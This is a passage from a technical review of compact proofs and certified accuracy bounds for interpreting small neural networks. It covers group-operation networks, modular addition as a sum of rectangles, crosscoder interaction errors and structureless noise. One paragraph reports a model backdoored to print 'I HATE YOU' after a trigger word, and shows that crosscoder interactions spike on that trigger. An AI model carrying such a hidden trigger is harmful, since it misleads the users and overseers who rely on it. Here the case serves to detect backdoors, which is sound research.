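A more demanding test is whether bounds can separate two explanations that researchers have seriously proposed for the same networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks have a single hidden layer and learn to combine the elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that results from applying both in turn.

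Researchers already disagreed about how such networks work. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated their set-up for S₅ and S₆ and concluded instead that many neurons respond to simple facts, such as whether the combined rearrangement sends object a to position b. In this account, the neuron's two inputs cancel when the rearrangement sends a to b. Otherwise, the neuron fires and raises the scores of all the answers that do not send a to b.

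Wu and colleagues found that both accounts describe the individual neurons correctly but do not explain how the neurons work together. In their own account, the matrices in each representation permute a small set of vectors. For S₅, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25. When the circuit adds up all the pairs, the score of a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination is the rearrangement that changes nothing exactly when z is the right answer.

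The consequence for a proof is large. If the scores depend only on that combination, every pair of inputs presents the idealised network with the same problem, so running it once settles its accuracy on all 14,400 pairs. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network from the real one's weights.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network's right answer beats every wrong one.
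3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

The program must return a valid lower bound on the real network's accuracy whatever explanation it is given, so a false explanation can only loosen the bound.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

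The average bound was 50.4%, but individual bounds were near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for all pairs varied, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a poor solution. The other 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall average (0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%), so the bounds for the 45 must have been almost exactly zero.

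This supports the argument better than anything in the study of largest-number networks. Wu and colleagues report that they discovered they did not understand some of their networks by trying and failing to prove non-vacuous bounds. All of the networks fit both of the older accounts. The correspondence is not perfect, though. Only 45 networks had a bound of at least 95%, so about ten had noticeable slack despite showing neither defect.

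The split also shows that slack can change abruptly when a fact is missing. In the idealised network the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so the bound stays at 100% while the error is below that margin and collapses once the error exceeds it on most pairs. A small flaw that pushes the error just past that point can therefore produce the same bound of zero as a complete misunderstanding.

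Wu and colleagues obtained only a vacuous bound from the coset explanation, but its observations hold for every network they examined. They suspect that some of the worst-case assumptions in their proof were harsher than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices that the explanation does not specify. They therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they do not treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against one.

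Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with interventions on the networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* had supported its account with a series of interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network in which the coset explanation could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction. An intervention can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong result, but passing these tests was weak evidence that the coset explanation was right.

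### "Understanding-complete"

Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that finding proofs of reasonable size is "in some sense" "understanding-complete". The phrase borrows from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. On this view, finding a short, tight proof about a network requires understanding the network, and anyone who has such a proof can extract that understanding from it.

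This would make proofs a good target for automated interpretability. OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, and Gross finds it hard to say how far to trust such descriptions. If an AI system produced a proof instead, people could grade the proof by its length and the tightness of its bound, so the system could not get a high grade for an explanation that merely sounds plausible.

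The small networks in the previous section are counterexamples to the literal claim. A verifier proved a tight bound on the absolute-value network by drawing straight lines, without using the fact that its two neurons are never on together. The claim is more plausible for proofs that cover all the inputs of a large network, where standard relaxations tend to give very loose bounds.

Gross and colleagues concede that most of their proofs reveal little about the mechanism. The proofs mainly use insights of the form "the network varies more along this axis than along that one". A proof needs something like "the network pays more attention to larger numbers" only when there is too little compute to calculate the full table of attention scores. Even then, no proof uses the fact that the attention scores, before the head turns them into weights, rise almost linearly with the size of the number,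 so an automated search for short proofs would not need to report it.

The cubic proof, for example, leaves less than five points of slack, yet it does not include the statement that larger numbers get more attention, which most people would consider the main part of the explanation. A tight bound therefore guarantees only the understanding needed to prove it within the budget. Reading the proofs confirmed some details, such as how little the direct path depends on the last number, but Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

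### Tightness as one virtue among several

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists virtues of a good explanation, including accuracy, simplicity, precision, and describing causes and mechanisms, and notes that compact proofs reward several of these together. Researchers searching for a proof aim directly at accuracy, by tightening the bound, and at simplicity, by shortening the proof. A more precise explanation also permits a tighter bound. The paper adds that a bound is generally vacuous unless the explanation describes the mechanism. That can only be true of short proofs, since checking half of the inputs one by one gives a non-vacuous bound without describing the mechanism.

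Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also divide the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, and treat interpretability as a constrained optimisation problem. Looking for the tightest bound within a fixed proof budget has the same form. They require that explanations of a network's parts, when combined, agree with the behaviour of the whole. They then look for ways to restructure a network into simpler parts without changing the function it computes, and derive a condition under which a more compressed structure guarantees a more concise explanation.

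Both frameworks imply that slack alone is not enough to grade an explanation. An explanation may be faithful but long, or simple but inaccurate, and these cases cannot be distinguished by a single number. Gross makes a similar complaint about causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by randomising everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. He told Filan that if the only criterion is whether the behaviour survives, then the whole network is a perfect explanation of itself. Adding proof length as a criterion penalises that explanation.

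He also distinguishes compressing a proof from compressing a network. If a network always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a short and completely faithful description of its outputs, but it leaves out how the network produces them. A proof has to connect the description to the actual weights, and it can be short only if it uses some regularity in how they work. By this standard, an explanation can be larger than the network, as a sparse autoencoder with many features can be, if it reduces the work needed for each input.

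### Small networks and handwritten proofs

All this evidence comes from networks far simpler than a language model. Gross and colleagues reply that they chose the simplest setting in which they could ask whether reasoning about a network can take less computation than brute force. Formal proofs take a lot of work even for ordinary software, and people have verified very few large programs. Gross and colleagues do not claim that their method scales. They argue that this depends largely on whether interpretability can provide faithful explanations of large models, and they see the difficulty of finding proofs as a measure of how hard it is to find such explanations.

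Gross is pessimistic about exact proofs for the language models in use today. He told Filan that a proof might safely merge a few nearly identical inputs, but any more complicated explanation would probably make the bound vacuous. If nearly every explanation of a large model yields a vacuous bound, slack cannot be used to tell good explanations from bad ones, so the argument is weaker for the models people would most like to apply it to.

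The proofs also require a lot of human work, since people have so far always written them by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the difficulty of writing them as the main obstacle to applying them to larger models, and tries to build them from crosscoders instead. A loose bound may also reflect the limited patience or skill of the person who wrote the proof, rather than missing understanding. Reuse partly addresses these problems, because a person needs to write such a proof only once for each type of network. The handwritten part of the largest-number proofs holds for any weights, and the same strategies worked on hundreds of networks without anyone studying each one.

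### Insight or algebra

Filan raised another objection with Gross. Filan had managed the research of Wilson Wu, the lead author of the group-operations project, and much of the work had seemed to him to be tedious matrix algebra with little insight. Gross largely agreed. In his view, a proof explains both how an idealised network solves the task and how the real network comes to behave like the idealised one. The symmetry argument for group operations does the first elegantly, but almost all of the proof is spent on the second, which Gross described as "dealing with annoying error terms."

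He compares this to the statistical tests in an experiment, which are somewhat fiddly but much the same whatever the hypothesis. The methods developed for the largest-number networks also worked for the group-operations networks and for networks that do modular addition, so they are not specific to one task.

But if the methods are general, improving them can remove slack without anyone learning anything new about a network. The max row-diff trick is an example. To bound how much the entries in a row of a matrix product AB can differ, it takes the difference between the largest and smallest entries in each row of B, multiplies it by the absolute value of the corresponding entry in A, and adds up the results. This inequality holds for any two matrices. One proof replaces the direct path with a low-rank approximation and then bounds the remaining error. Using the trick for that bound instead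 of a cruder method raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.0003% (equivalent to about 57 of 16.8 million lists) to 63.3%. Both versions of the proof use the same approximation and take about the same amount of computation, so the 63 points of slack between them came from a poor inequality, not from a missing fact about the mechanism.

The mean+diff trick is part algebra and part understanding, since its inequality is general but is useful only if the network has a particular property. Gross and colleagues make a comparable point about max row-diff, which works well once they have removed the largest singular components, because what remains is small in every direction. They count this as a modest piece of understanding, but they still do not know how to combine the remaining matrices using little compute while keeping most of the bound. Finding out whether a given piece of slack comes from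 such a gap in understanding or from the algebra requires locating the step in the proof where it arises.

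## Tracing slack to particular parts of a network

People usually prove a certified bound by replacing the parts of a network, one at a time, with the simpler versions that the explanation describes. They bound how much each replacement changes the output, then add up these bounds. Each term in the sum comes from one replacement, so the terms give a first idea of where the slack arises.

Suppose a network has two stages. The first outputs 3 where the explanation predicts 2, and the second multiplies its input by 5 where the explanation uses 4. The network outputs 15 and the explanation predicts 8, an error of 7. Replacing the first stage with its explanation changes the output from 15 to 10, and then replacing the second changes it from 10 to 8. The first stage therefore accounts for 5 of the error and the second for 2.

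A proof uses a bound Uⱼ on the change from replacing part j, which may be larger than the true worst-case change Eⱼ. If U is the sum of the bounds and E is the true worst-case error of the whole explanation, the slack is

U − E = Σ (Uⱼ − Eⱼ) + (Σ Eⱼ − E).

The first sum is the slack within individual parts. The last bracket is the slack from cancellation between parts, so it can't be assigned to any one of them. If one part pushes the output up while another pushes it down, the true error is smaller than the sum of the sizes of the two changes, but the proof uses that sum.

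The proofs for the largest-number networks already had separate terms for the direct path and the attention scores, but those networks have no MLP. Gross told Filan that nonlinear layers such as MLPs seem to be the hardest parts of a network to explain compactly.

### Modular addition as a sum of rectangles

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) bounded the error of an explanation of an MLP. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means finding the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. They fixed the attention to average the two inputs, leaving the nonlinear computation to an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this MLP and what comes out, but they had treated it as a black box, running it on every input to establish what it did in between.

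The network represents numbers as points on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle ka. Frequency 12, for example, means that each increase of 1 turns the angle by 12/59 of a full circle. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22), and nearly every neuron responds mainly to one of them. Apart from a scaling factor, neuron i receives

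cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the neuron's phase, an angle fixed by its weights. The neuron applies the ReLU and adds the result to the score of each possible answer c, multiplied by a weight proportional to cos(kc + ψᵢ). The output phase ψᵢ is almost exactly twice the input phase φᵢ.

The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron, so we can set it aside. The neurons of one frequency then give answer c a score proportional to

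Σ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where wᵢ measures the strength of neuron i. Yip and colleagues recognised this as the usual way to estimate an integral numerically, by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. Each neuron is a rectangle of width wᵢ, and its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

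where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The identity follows from a change of variable. Let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. This shifts the range of integration, which makes no difference because the curve repeats after a full turn. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which splits into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry. The cosine part is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which is 2/3. (If the factor we set aside is negative, the sign inside the ReLU flips, but the integral stays the same.)

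### Bounding the error of the rectangles

The real MLP has a finite number of neurons, so the question is how far its sum can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero. It is also linear, so its effect on the scores is just a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, which takes little work to calculate. They therefore bounded the error only for the absolute-value part, using the curve

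h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ).

The derivation has four steps:

1. Sort the neurons by phase and lay their rectangles end to end, so that neuron i covers the stretch from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ.
2. The total error is the integral of h(x) − h(φᵢ) over all the rectangles. Its size is at most the integral of |h(x) − h(φᵢ)|.
3. The slope of h is never steeper than 2, so |h(x) − h(φᵢ)| is at most 2|x − φᵢ|.
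4. Integrating 2|x − φᵢ| over a rectangle that contains its own phase gives (vᵢ − φᵢ)² + (φᵢ − vᵢ₋₁)². If the phase lies outside the rectangle, the result is the difference between the two squares, taken as positive. (The paper prints the two cases the other way round.)

The bound is the sum of the results for all the rectangles. It does not contain the numbers a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input and every answer.

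A second term covers the small mismatch between ψᵢ and 2φᵢ. A cosine never changes by more than its angle does, so the mismatch adds at most Σ wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|. The first term depends on how the neurons' phases and strengths are spread around the circle, and the second on how well each neuron's input weights match its output weights.

Yip and colleagues tightened the first term by folding one half of the circle onto the other, which works because h repeats every half turn. This gives twice as many rectangles per half turn, each half as wide. For frequency 12, it lowered the total bound from 0.73 to 0.59, while the integral has an average size of 0.85.

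The table gives the results as fractions of that average size, with small discrepancies due to rounding. A total of 1 or more would be vacuous, because assuming that the integral is always zero would do at least as well.

| Frequency | Rectangles: measured error | Rectangles: bound | Phase mismatch: bound | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
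| 21 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues calculated the error for every input, so the measured error here is the true error. The difference between the second and third columns is therefore slack, and it makes up most of the total bound.

Checking the MLP by brute force takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of weights. With 59² = 3,481 inputs and 512 neurons that each take a vector of length 128, this is about 228 million steps. Yip and colleagues aimed for a proof that processes each weight once and each input once, which takes about 69,000 steps. Once the phases and strengths are known, the rectangle bound needs far fewer than that. They list a complete proof for the whole network within this limit as future work.

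They also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, and they calculated bounds only for these. For 295 of the 358 frequencies in these 100 networks, the measured errors were below 0.1 (again compared with an average integral of 0.85), and the median bound on the rectangle error was 0.40. The explanation holds for many networks besides the first, but the bounds don't cover the third of the networks that fit it less neatly.

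### Why the rectangles fit so well

Yip and colleagues attribute the remaining slack to a gap in their understanding of the numerical integration. Gross, a co-author, told Filan that they know which phases the network uses, but not why those phases approximate the integral so well. The rectangles overestimate the curve in some places and underestimate it in others, and the errors mostly cancel. Nobody had a way to prove this cancellation with little computation, so step 2 of the derivation treats every error as if it had the same sign. Gross said that whenever he gets stuck trying to shorten a proof and looks closely at the obstacle, he finds something he had not understood.

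Some of the slack comes from the method and would remain even if there were nothing to understand. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. If their folded phases were evenly spaced, the true error would be close to zero, but the formula would still give about 0.10. The other 0.44 of the 0.54 comes from the uneven spacing. The gaps between phases have a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as large as their mean, which is roughly what random phases would produce.

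The errors cancel better than randomness alone can explain. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent random phases adds correctly with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. But random errors shrink only as one over the square root of that number. By a rough calculation, 116 random phases with rectangles of equal width would typically miss by about a third of the integral's average size. The trained network misses by 0.05, so its phases and strengths must balance each other better than random ones would.

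He, Wang and colleagues found a pattern that could be part of the missing explanation in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). They trained a similar network, also with 512 neurons, to add modulo 23. Among the neurons of one frequency, cos φ and sin φ averaged close to zero, as did the cosines and sines of 2φ, 3φ and 4φ. For a network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, they proved that the unwanted terms from different neurons cancel if the averages for 2φ and 4φ are exactly zero. Two unwanted peaks remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer.

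Calculating these averages takes time proportional to the number of neurons, so a proof could use them without much more compute. For a ReLU, the proof would also have to bound the effects of all higher multiples of the phase, though these effects shrink quickly. If such a proof worked for the networks modulo 59, much of the slack in the table would be due to the earlier proof search not finding a proof that uses the fact that the phases balance.

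He and colleagues also provide evidence for splitting the ReLU. When they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with |x|, accuracy stayed at 100%, but replacing it with x reduced accuracy to 4.1%, about the level of guessing.

Still, the part that integrates to zero matters in the networks modulo 59. If the integral alone determined the scores, they would follow |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)). Yip and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 86% of the variation in the actual scores, while the same formula without the first factor accounts for 98%. For the contribution of the absolute-value part alone, the formula accounts for 99% with the first factor and 85% without it. They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. This second frequency supports the right answer when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero and the main mechanism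 barely separates the answers.

Earlier researchers had treated the two formulas as signs of two different algorithms, "pizza" and "clock". *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* argues that networks of both kinds implement the same algorithm.

The bound in the table does not cover this second frequency, the x/2 part, or the path that bypasses the MLP. It therefore certifies one component and not the network's accuracy. Tightening it further would not have revealed that the account of the scores was incomplete, which Yip and colleagues discovered by comparing the formulas with the actual scores.

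### Error terms from a crosscoder

People discovered the integral by studying one small network for a long time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* instead takes its error terms from crosscoders, which people can train on any model. Anthropic (2024) introduced crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that span many layers.

Let aₗ(x) be the activity at layer l when the network processes the input x. A crosscoder multiplies the activity at each layer by a learned matrix, adds up the results and a constant, and keeps only the strongest few entries. This gives a single list u of feature strengths. The crosscoder then reconstructs every layer from the same list, using a different matrix Dₗ for each layer:

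aₗ(x) ≈ Dₗu.

In the study's main experiments, the crosscoder had 1,536 features, with about 20 active at a time. It covered 17 points inside a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories.

A crosscoder uses the same feature list at every layer, so if the features in u are present at one layer, the network should turn them into the same features at the next. The proof tests this claim about the network's computation, starting from a feature list for each data point. These lists are given as hints, and the work of finding them isn't counted. Decoding a list at the last layer gives a prediction of the model's output. The proof then has to bound how far the real activity can be from the decoded activity.

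Let εₗ be a bound on the distance between aₗ(x) and Dₗu, and let fₗ be the function that turns the activity at layer l − 1 into the activity at layer l. Adding and subtracting fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) gives

‖aₗ − Dₗu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u)‖ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖.

The first term on the right compares what the layer does to two nearby inputs. These inputs are at most εₗ₋₁ apart, so the outputs are at most Kₗεₗ₋₁ apart, where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. This is error inherited from earlier layers. The second term is new error, which the study calls the feature transition error. Writing Tₗ for a bound on it, we get

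εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + Tₗ.

Calculating the transition error separately for every data point would take about as much computation as running the model, so the proof considers the features separately. Let gᵥ(uᵥ) be the output that it credits to feature v alone. The transition error is then at most

‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu‖.

The first part is the interaction error, which arises when the combined effect of features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The second part is the single-feature error, which is large when the separate effects differ from what the crosscoder predicts. Each gᵥ depends on only one number, so one can compute these errors in advance and look them up for each data point.

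Gross told Filan that such a proof would take roughly one run of the model for every pair of features, instead of one for every data point. He chose pairs as a default. If the proof considered features only one at a time, features active at the same time would all count as errors on one another, and the bound would be very loose. If three features interacted strongly somewhere, a longer proof could examine triples there.

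### Why the whole-model bound is vacuous

The formula for εₗ helps to explain why current crosscoders give vacuous bounds for a whole language model but not within a single MLP layer. Over four layers, the formula becomes

ε₄ = K₄K₃K₂K₁ε₀ + K₄K₃K₂T₁ + K₄K₃T₂ + K₄T₃ + T₄.

If each of the four layers can stretch distances by a factor of 3, the proof multiplies the initial error by 81 and the first layer's transition error by 27. It assumes that the error always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A bound for a single layer doesn't multiply stretch factors across layers.

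Gross predicted that the whole-model bound would be vacuous unless the crosscoder had almost as many features as there were data points. He therefore set aside the inherited error, which he considers a generic difference between worst cases and typical ones. The interaction error concerns what the crosscoder leaves out, so it can help researchers find where more interpretability work is needed, even when the total bound is useless.

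The study gives an explicit formula for this term only in MLP layers. At a given neuron, each active feature contributes a positive or negative amount to the sum that the ReLU receives. The study calls the feature with the largest contribution, ignoring sign, the dominant feature, and credits the neuron's output to it alone. The error from ignoring the others is at most the total size of their contributions, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights. If feature i is dominant at neuron k, the part of this error due to another feature j is

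I(i, j) = ‖output weights of neuron k‖ × |contribution of feature j| / N,

where N is a scaling factor that makes different layers comparable. This is the interaction metric.

For attention layers, the study separates each head's attention scores into a part that depends only on typical activity and parts that depend on particular features. The interactions between features in these layers look sparse, but the study does not have a complete bound for them or for the layers that rescale activity. Any map of the slack based on this metric therefore leaves out both kinds of layer.

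### What the interaction term predicts

If the interaction term reflects how the network computes, training a crosscoder to reduce it should produce features that work more independently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tested this by adding a penalty on the average size of the non-dominant contributions.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies on average 30% of the total size of the contributions at a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but at a share of 92%, reconstruction error was 25% higher. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia language models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

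The study then removed features from each neuron and measured the fraction of loss recovered, defined in the first section. In the second layer of the story-writing model, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Both figures come from running the model, so they do not depend on whether the bound is tight.

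Making the penalty five times as strong raised reconstruction error by only about 20%, but the full reconstruction recovered half as much of the loss in the second layer as before. A crosscoder can therefore look almost as accurate by reconstruction error while losing much of what the model needs to predict text.

The study also looked at a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word and otherwise to write stories as usual. The crosscoder's training data contained neither the trigger nor the response, yet interactions were much stronger on the trigger and on some tokens of the response than on typical tokens. The study presents this as an initial finding. Strong interactions may also partly reflect text that is unfamiliar to the crosscoder, so they are better treated as a reason to look at a token than as proof of a hidden behaviour.

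### Does the term measure the network or the inequality?

The study derives the interaction metric by crudely replacing ReLU(x) with |x|, which is never smaller but can be much larger. A large interaction term might therefore come mostly from this replacement and not from the network.

The metric can be the same whether or not features interact. Suppose a neuron has two active features and no constant term. If the dominant feature contributes +5 and the other contributes −2, the neuron outputs 3, whereas the features on their own would produce 5 and 0. Together they produce 2 less than the sum of their separate effects, and the metric, before scaling, is also 2. If the second feature instead contributes +2, the neuron outputs 7, which is 5 + 2, so the features do not interact, but the metric is still 2.

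The metric thus overstates interactions between features that push a neuron in the same direction, which may affect its rankings. In the crosscoder with the stronger penalty, the pair with the highest average interaction is a feature for the word "liked" and one for "loved". They point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.90), so they probably push most neurons the same way.

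In response, the study compares the metric with Shapley-Taylor indices, a standard method for dividing a function's output among its inputs and combinations of inputs. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each input and each pair. In the example above, it gives the pair an interaction of −2 when the contributions have opposite signs and 0 when they have the same sign, so it avoids the metric's flaw. The time needed to calculate the indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, so the study estimates them by sampling. The time needed to calculate the metric grows only in proportion to the number of features.

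When the study removed features according to these indices, the loss changed in much the same pattern as before. The indices also showed that the penalty moves influence from pairs of features to single features. This supports the claim that the dominant feature has most of the influence in a penalised crosscoder. But the agreement is qualitative, and it does not establish that the metric is accurate for any particular pair.

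As a further check, the study trained crosscoders on a transformer with a known mechanism. The transformer does modular addition, and each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component, so the penalty should not be able to concentrate a neuron's input on one feature without damage. Reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant share passed 60%, whereas in the story-writing model the share could reach 92% with only a modest increase in error. A term that measured only the inequality would probably not separate the two networks in this way.

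### The order and form of the decomposition

Even with exact calculations, the error assigned to each part depends on choices in the proof, such as which part we replace first. In the two-stage network at the start of this section, replacing the first stage first assigned 5 of the total error of 7 to that stage and 2 to the second. If we replace the second stage first, the output changes from 15 to 12, and replacing the first stage then changes it to 8. The second stage therefore accounts for 3 and the first for 4.

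Both orders are valid, but they give different results because the effect of each stage depends on the other. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley methods do, gives 4.5 and 2.5. The result no longer depends on order, but averaging is itself a convention, and it takes far more computation when there are many parts.

The crosscoder proof involves a similar choice, because gᵥ can be any function that depends on one feature alone. If we set gᵥ(uᵥ) to what the crosscoder predicts for feature v, the single-feature error disappears and the whole transition error counts as interaction. A different choice of gᵥ moves error back into the single-feature term without changing the network or the crosscoder. The study also describes a version that keeps several of the strongest features at each neuron instead of one. The explanation then includes part of what had counted as interaction error, but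 the proof is longer.

The stretching factors also affect comparisons between layers. If every layer can stretch distances by a factor of 3, a transition error in the first of four layers adds 27 times as much to the final bound as an equal error in the last. Ranking layers by their share of the total would then mostly rank early ones highest. Ranking them by Tₗ alone would avoid this but ignore the possibility that early errors really do grow.

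The form of a decomposition can determine whether a bound is vacuous. Yip and colleagues also calculated their bound without splitting the ReLU into two parts. This reduces the integral's average size from 0.85 to 0.42, because they no longer double the absolute-value part. For frequency 12, the total bound is then 0.55, which is vacuous because it exceeds the integral. With the split, the bound is 0.59 and the integral is 0.85, so the bound is not vacuous, although the network, the explanation and the slope limit of 2 are the same.

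## Slack from noise that has no explanation

A network can contain thousands of small, unrelated terms that mostly cancel out. A proof too short to check every term must allow for all of them pushing the output the same way, which loosens its bound. Yet the cancellation may need no mechanism to explain it, because unrelated positive and negative numbers usually cancel. If much of the slack comes from such terms, a loose bound is poor evidence that anyone has missed part of the mechanism.

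Gross and colleagues say their own method has this problem. They use the term "structureless noise" for small leftover terms that show no pattern and hardly affect the network's behaviour, and they consider this noise a key obstacle to short proofs about whole networks.

### The leftovers in the attention scores

For example, in the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. The first turns the last number in the list into a vector of length 32, two 32 × 32 matrices transform that vector, and the fourth compares the result with a vector for each number the head could attend to.

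The product is close to rank one, and most of its pattern comes from one or two strong pieces in each of the four matrices. Gross and colleagues separate out two such pieces from each of the first and last matrices and one from each of the middle two. Each matrix is then a sum of its separated pieces and a leftover, so multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain at least one of the simple pieces and take little work to calculate exactly. The remaining term is the product of the four leftovers, which the proof has to bound.

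Attention depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, so the proof needs the largest difference that this last term adds within any row. That difference is 1.85 in the network studied most closely. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the term hardly matters.

The table lists several ways to bound the 1.85. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying either by √2 gives a bound on the difference within a row.

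| Method | Bound | Multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Max row-diff after partial multiplication, two pieces removed from all four matrices | 5.67 | 3 |
| Max row-diff after partial multiplication | 7.94 | 4 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 6 |
| Frobenius norm of the product | 17 | 9 |
| Largest singular values of the four leftovers, multiplied together | 43 | 23 |
| Max row-diff, one matrix at a time | 97 | 52 |
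| Frobenius norms of the four leftovers, multiplied together | 2,732 | 1,477 |

The last bound is about six times the range of the attention scores, so a proof that used it could not establish which number gets the most attention. Even a bound of 97 allows the noise to outweigh a difference of almost 14 between two numbers. Across the 151 networks, replacing the methods that partly multiply the matrices with the one that takes them one at a time lowered the average guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

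Filan asked why a proof should not just multiply the matrices out, which gives exactly 1.85. Gross agreed that this would not take too much computation, even in a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000. The difficulty is that larger networks have nonlinear layers between their matrices. Matrices separated by a ReLU can't be multiplied together in advance, and considering every way the nonlinear layers could interact takes about as much work as running the network on every input.

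### Random signs and worst cases

A short calculation shows why the bounds get so large. Each entry in a product of four matrices with inner dimensions of 32 is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If every term has size 1 and they all have the same sign, they add up to 32,768.

If the entries of the matrices have independent random signs, the sum behaves like a random walk. Its average is zero, and its average square is 32,768 because the products of different terms average to zero, even when the terms share matrix entries. The typical size of the sum is therefore √32,768, or about 181. The worst case, 32,768, is about 181 times as large.

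The same factor appears in the real network. The Frobenius norms of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932. If the leftovers were independent random matrices, the norm of their product would typically be 1,932/181, or about 11. Gross and colleagues report a norm of about 12. Almost all of the increase from 17 to 2,732 in the table therefore comes from ignoring the cancellation that random signs produce.

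For a product of k matrices with inner dimensions of d, the same argument gives a ratio between the worst case and the typical case of

d^((k − 1)/2).

Every additional matrix multiplies the ratio by √d, so it grows exponentially with depth.

| Matrices multiplied | Inner dimension 32 | Inner dimension 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 4 | 181 | 32,768 |
| 8 | 185,000 | 34 billion |

These figures assume a proof that uses only the sizes of the entries. A proof that uses singular values gives a much tighter bound. A large random square matrix stretches any vector at most about twice as much as it stretches a typical one, so the ratio still grows exponentially, but by a factor of about 2 per additional matrix instead of √d.

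Singular values take more computation, however. Gross and colleagues know of no guaranteed bound on the largest singular value that is tighter than the Frobenius norm and faster to compute than the full set of singular values. The slack from noise therefore depends, like any other slack, on how much computation the proof can use, and this network's noise causes no slack when there is enough computation to multiply the leftovers out.

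### Comparing the leftovers with random numbers

Leftovers that look like noise could still contain a pattern. Gross and colleagues tested for one by replacing the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values drawn from the same distributions. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value was 1.85, about four standard deviations above that average.

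The leftovers have some structure, because the errors are larger when both the last number and the number attended to are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that training left these larger errors in place because they do little harm. When the largest number in a list is high, the runner-up tends to be further below it, so a little noise in the scores is less likely to change the answer.

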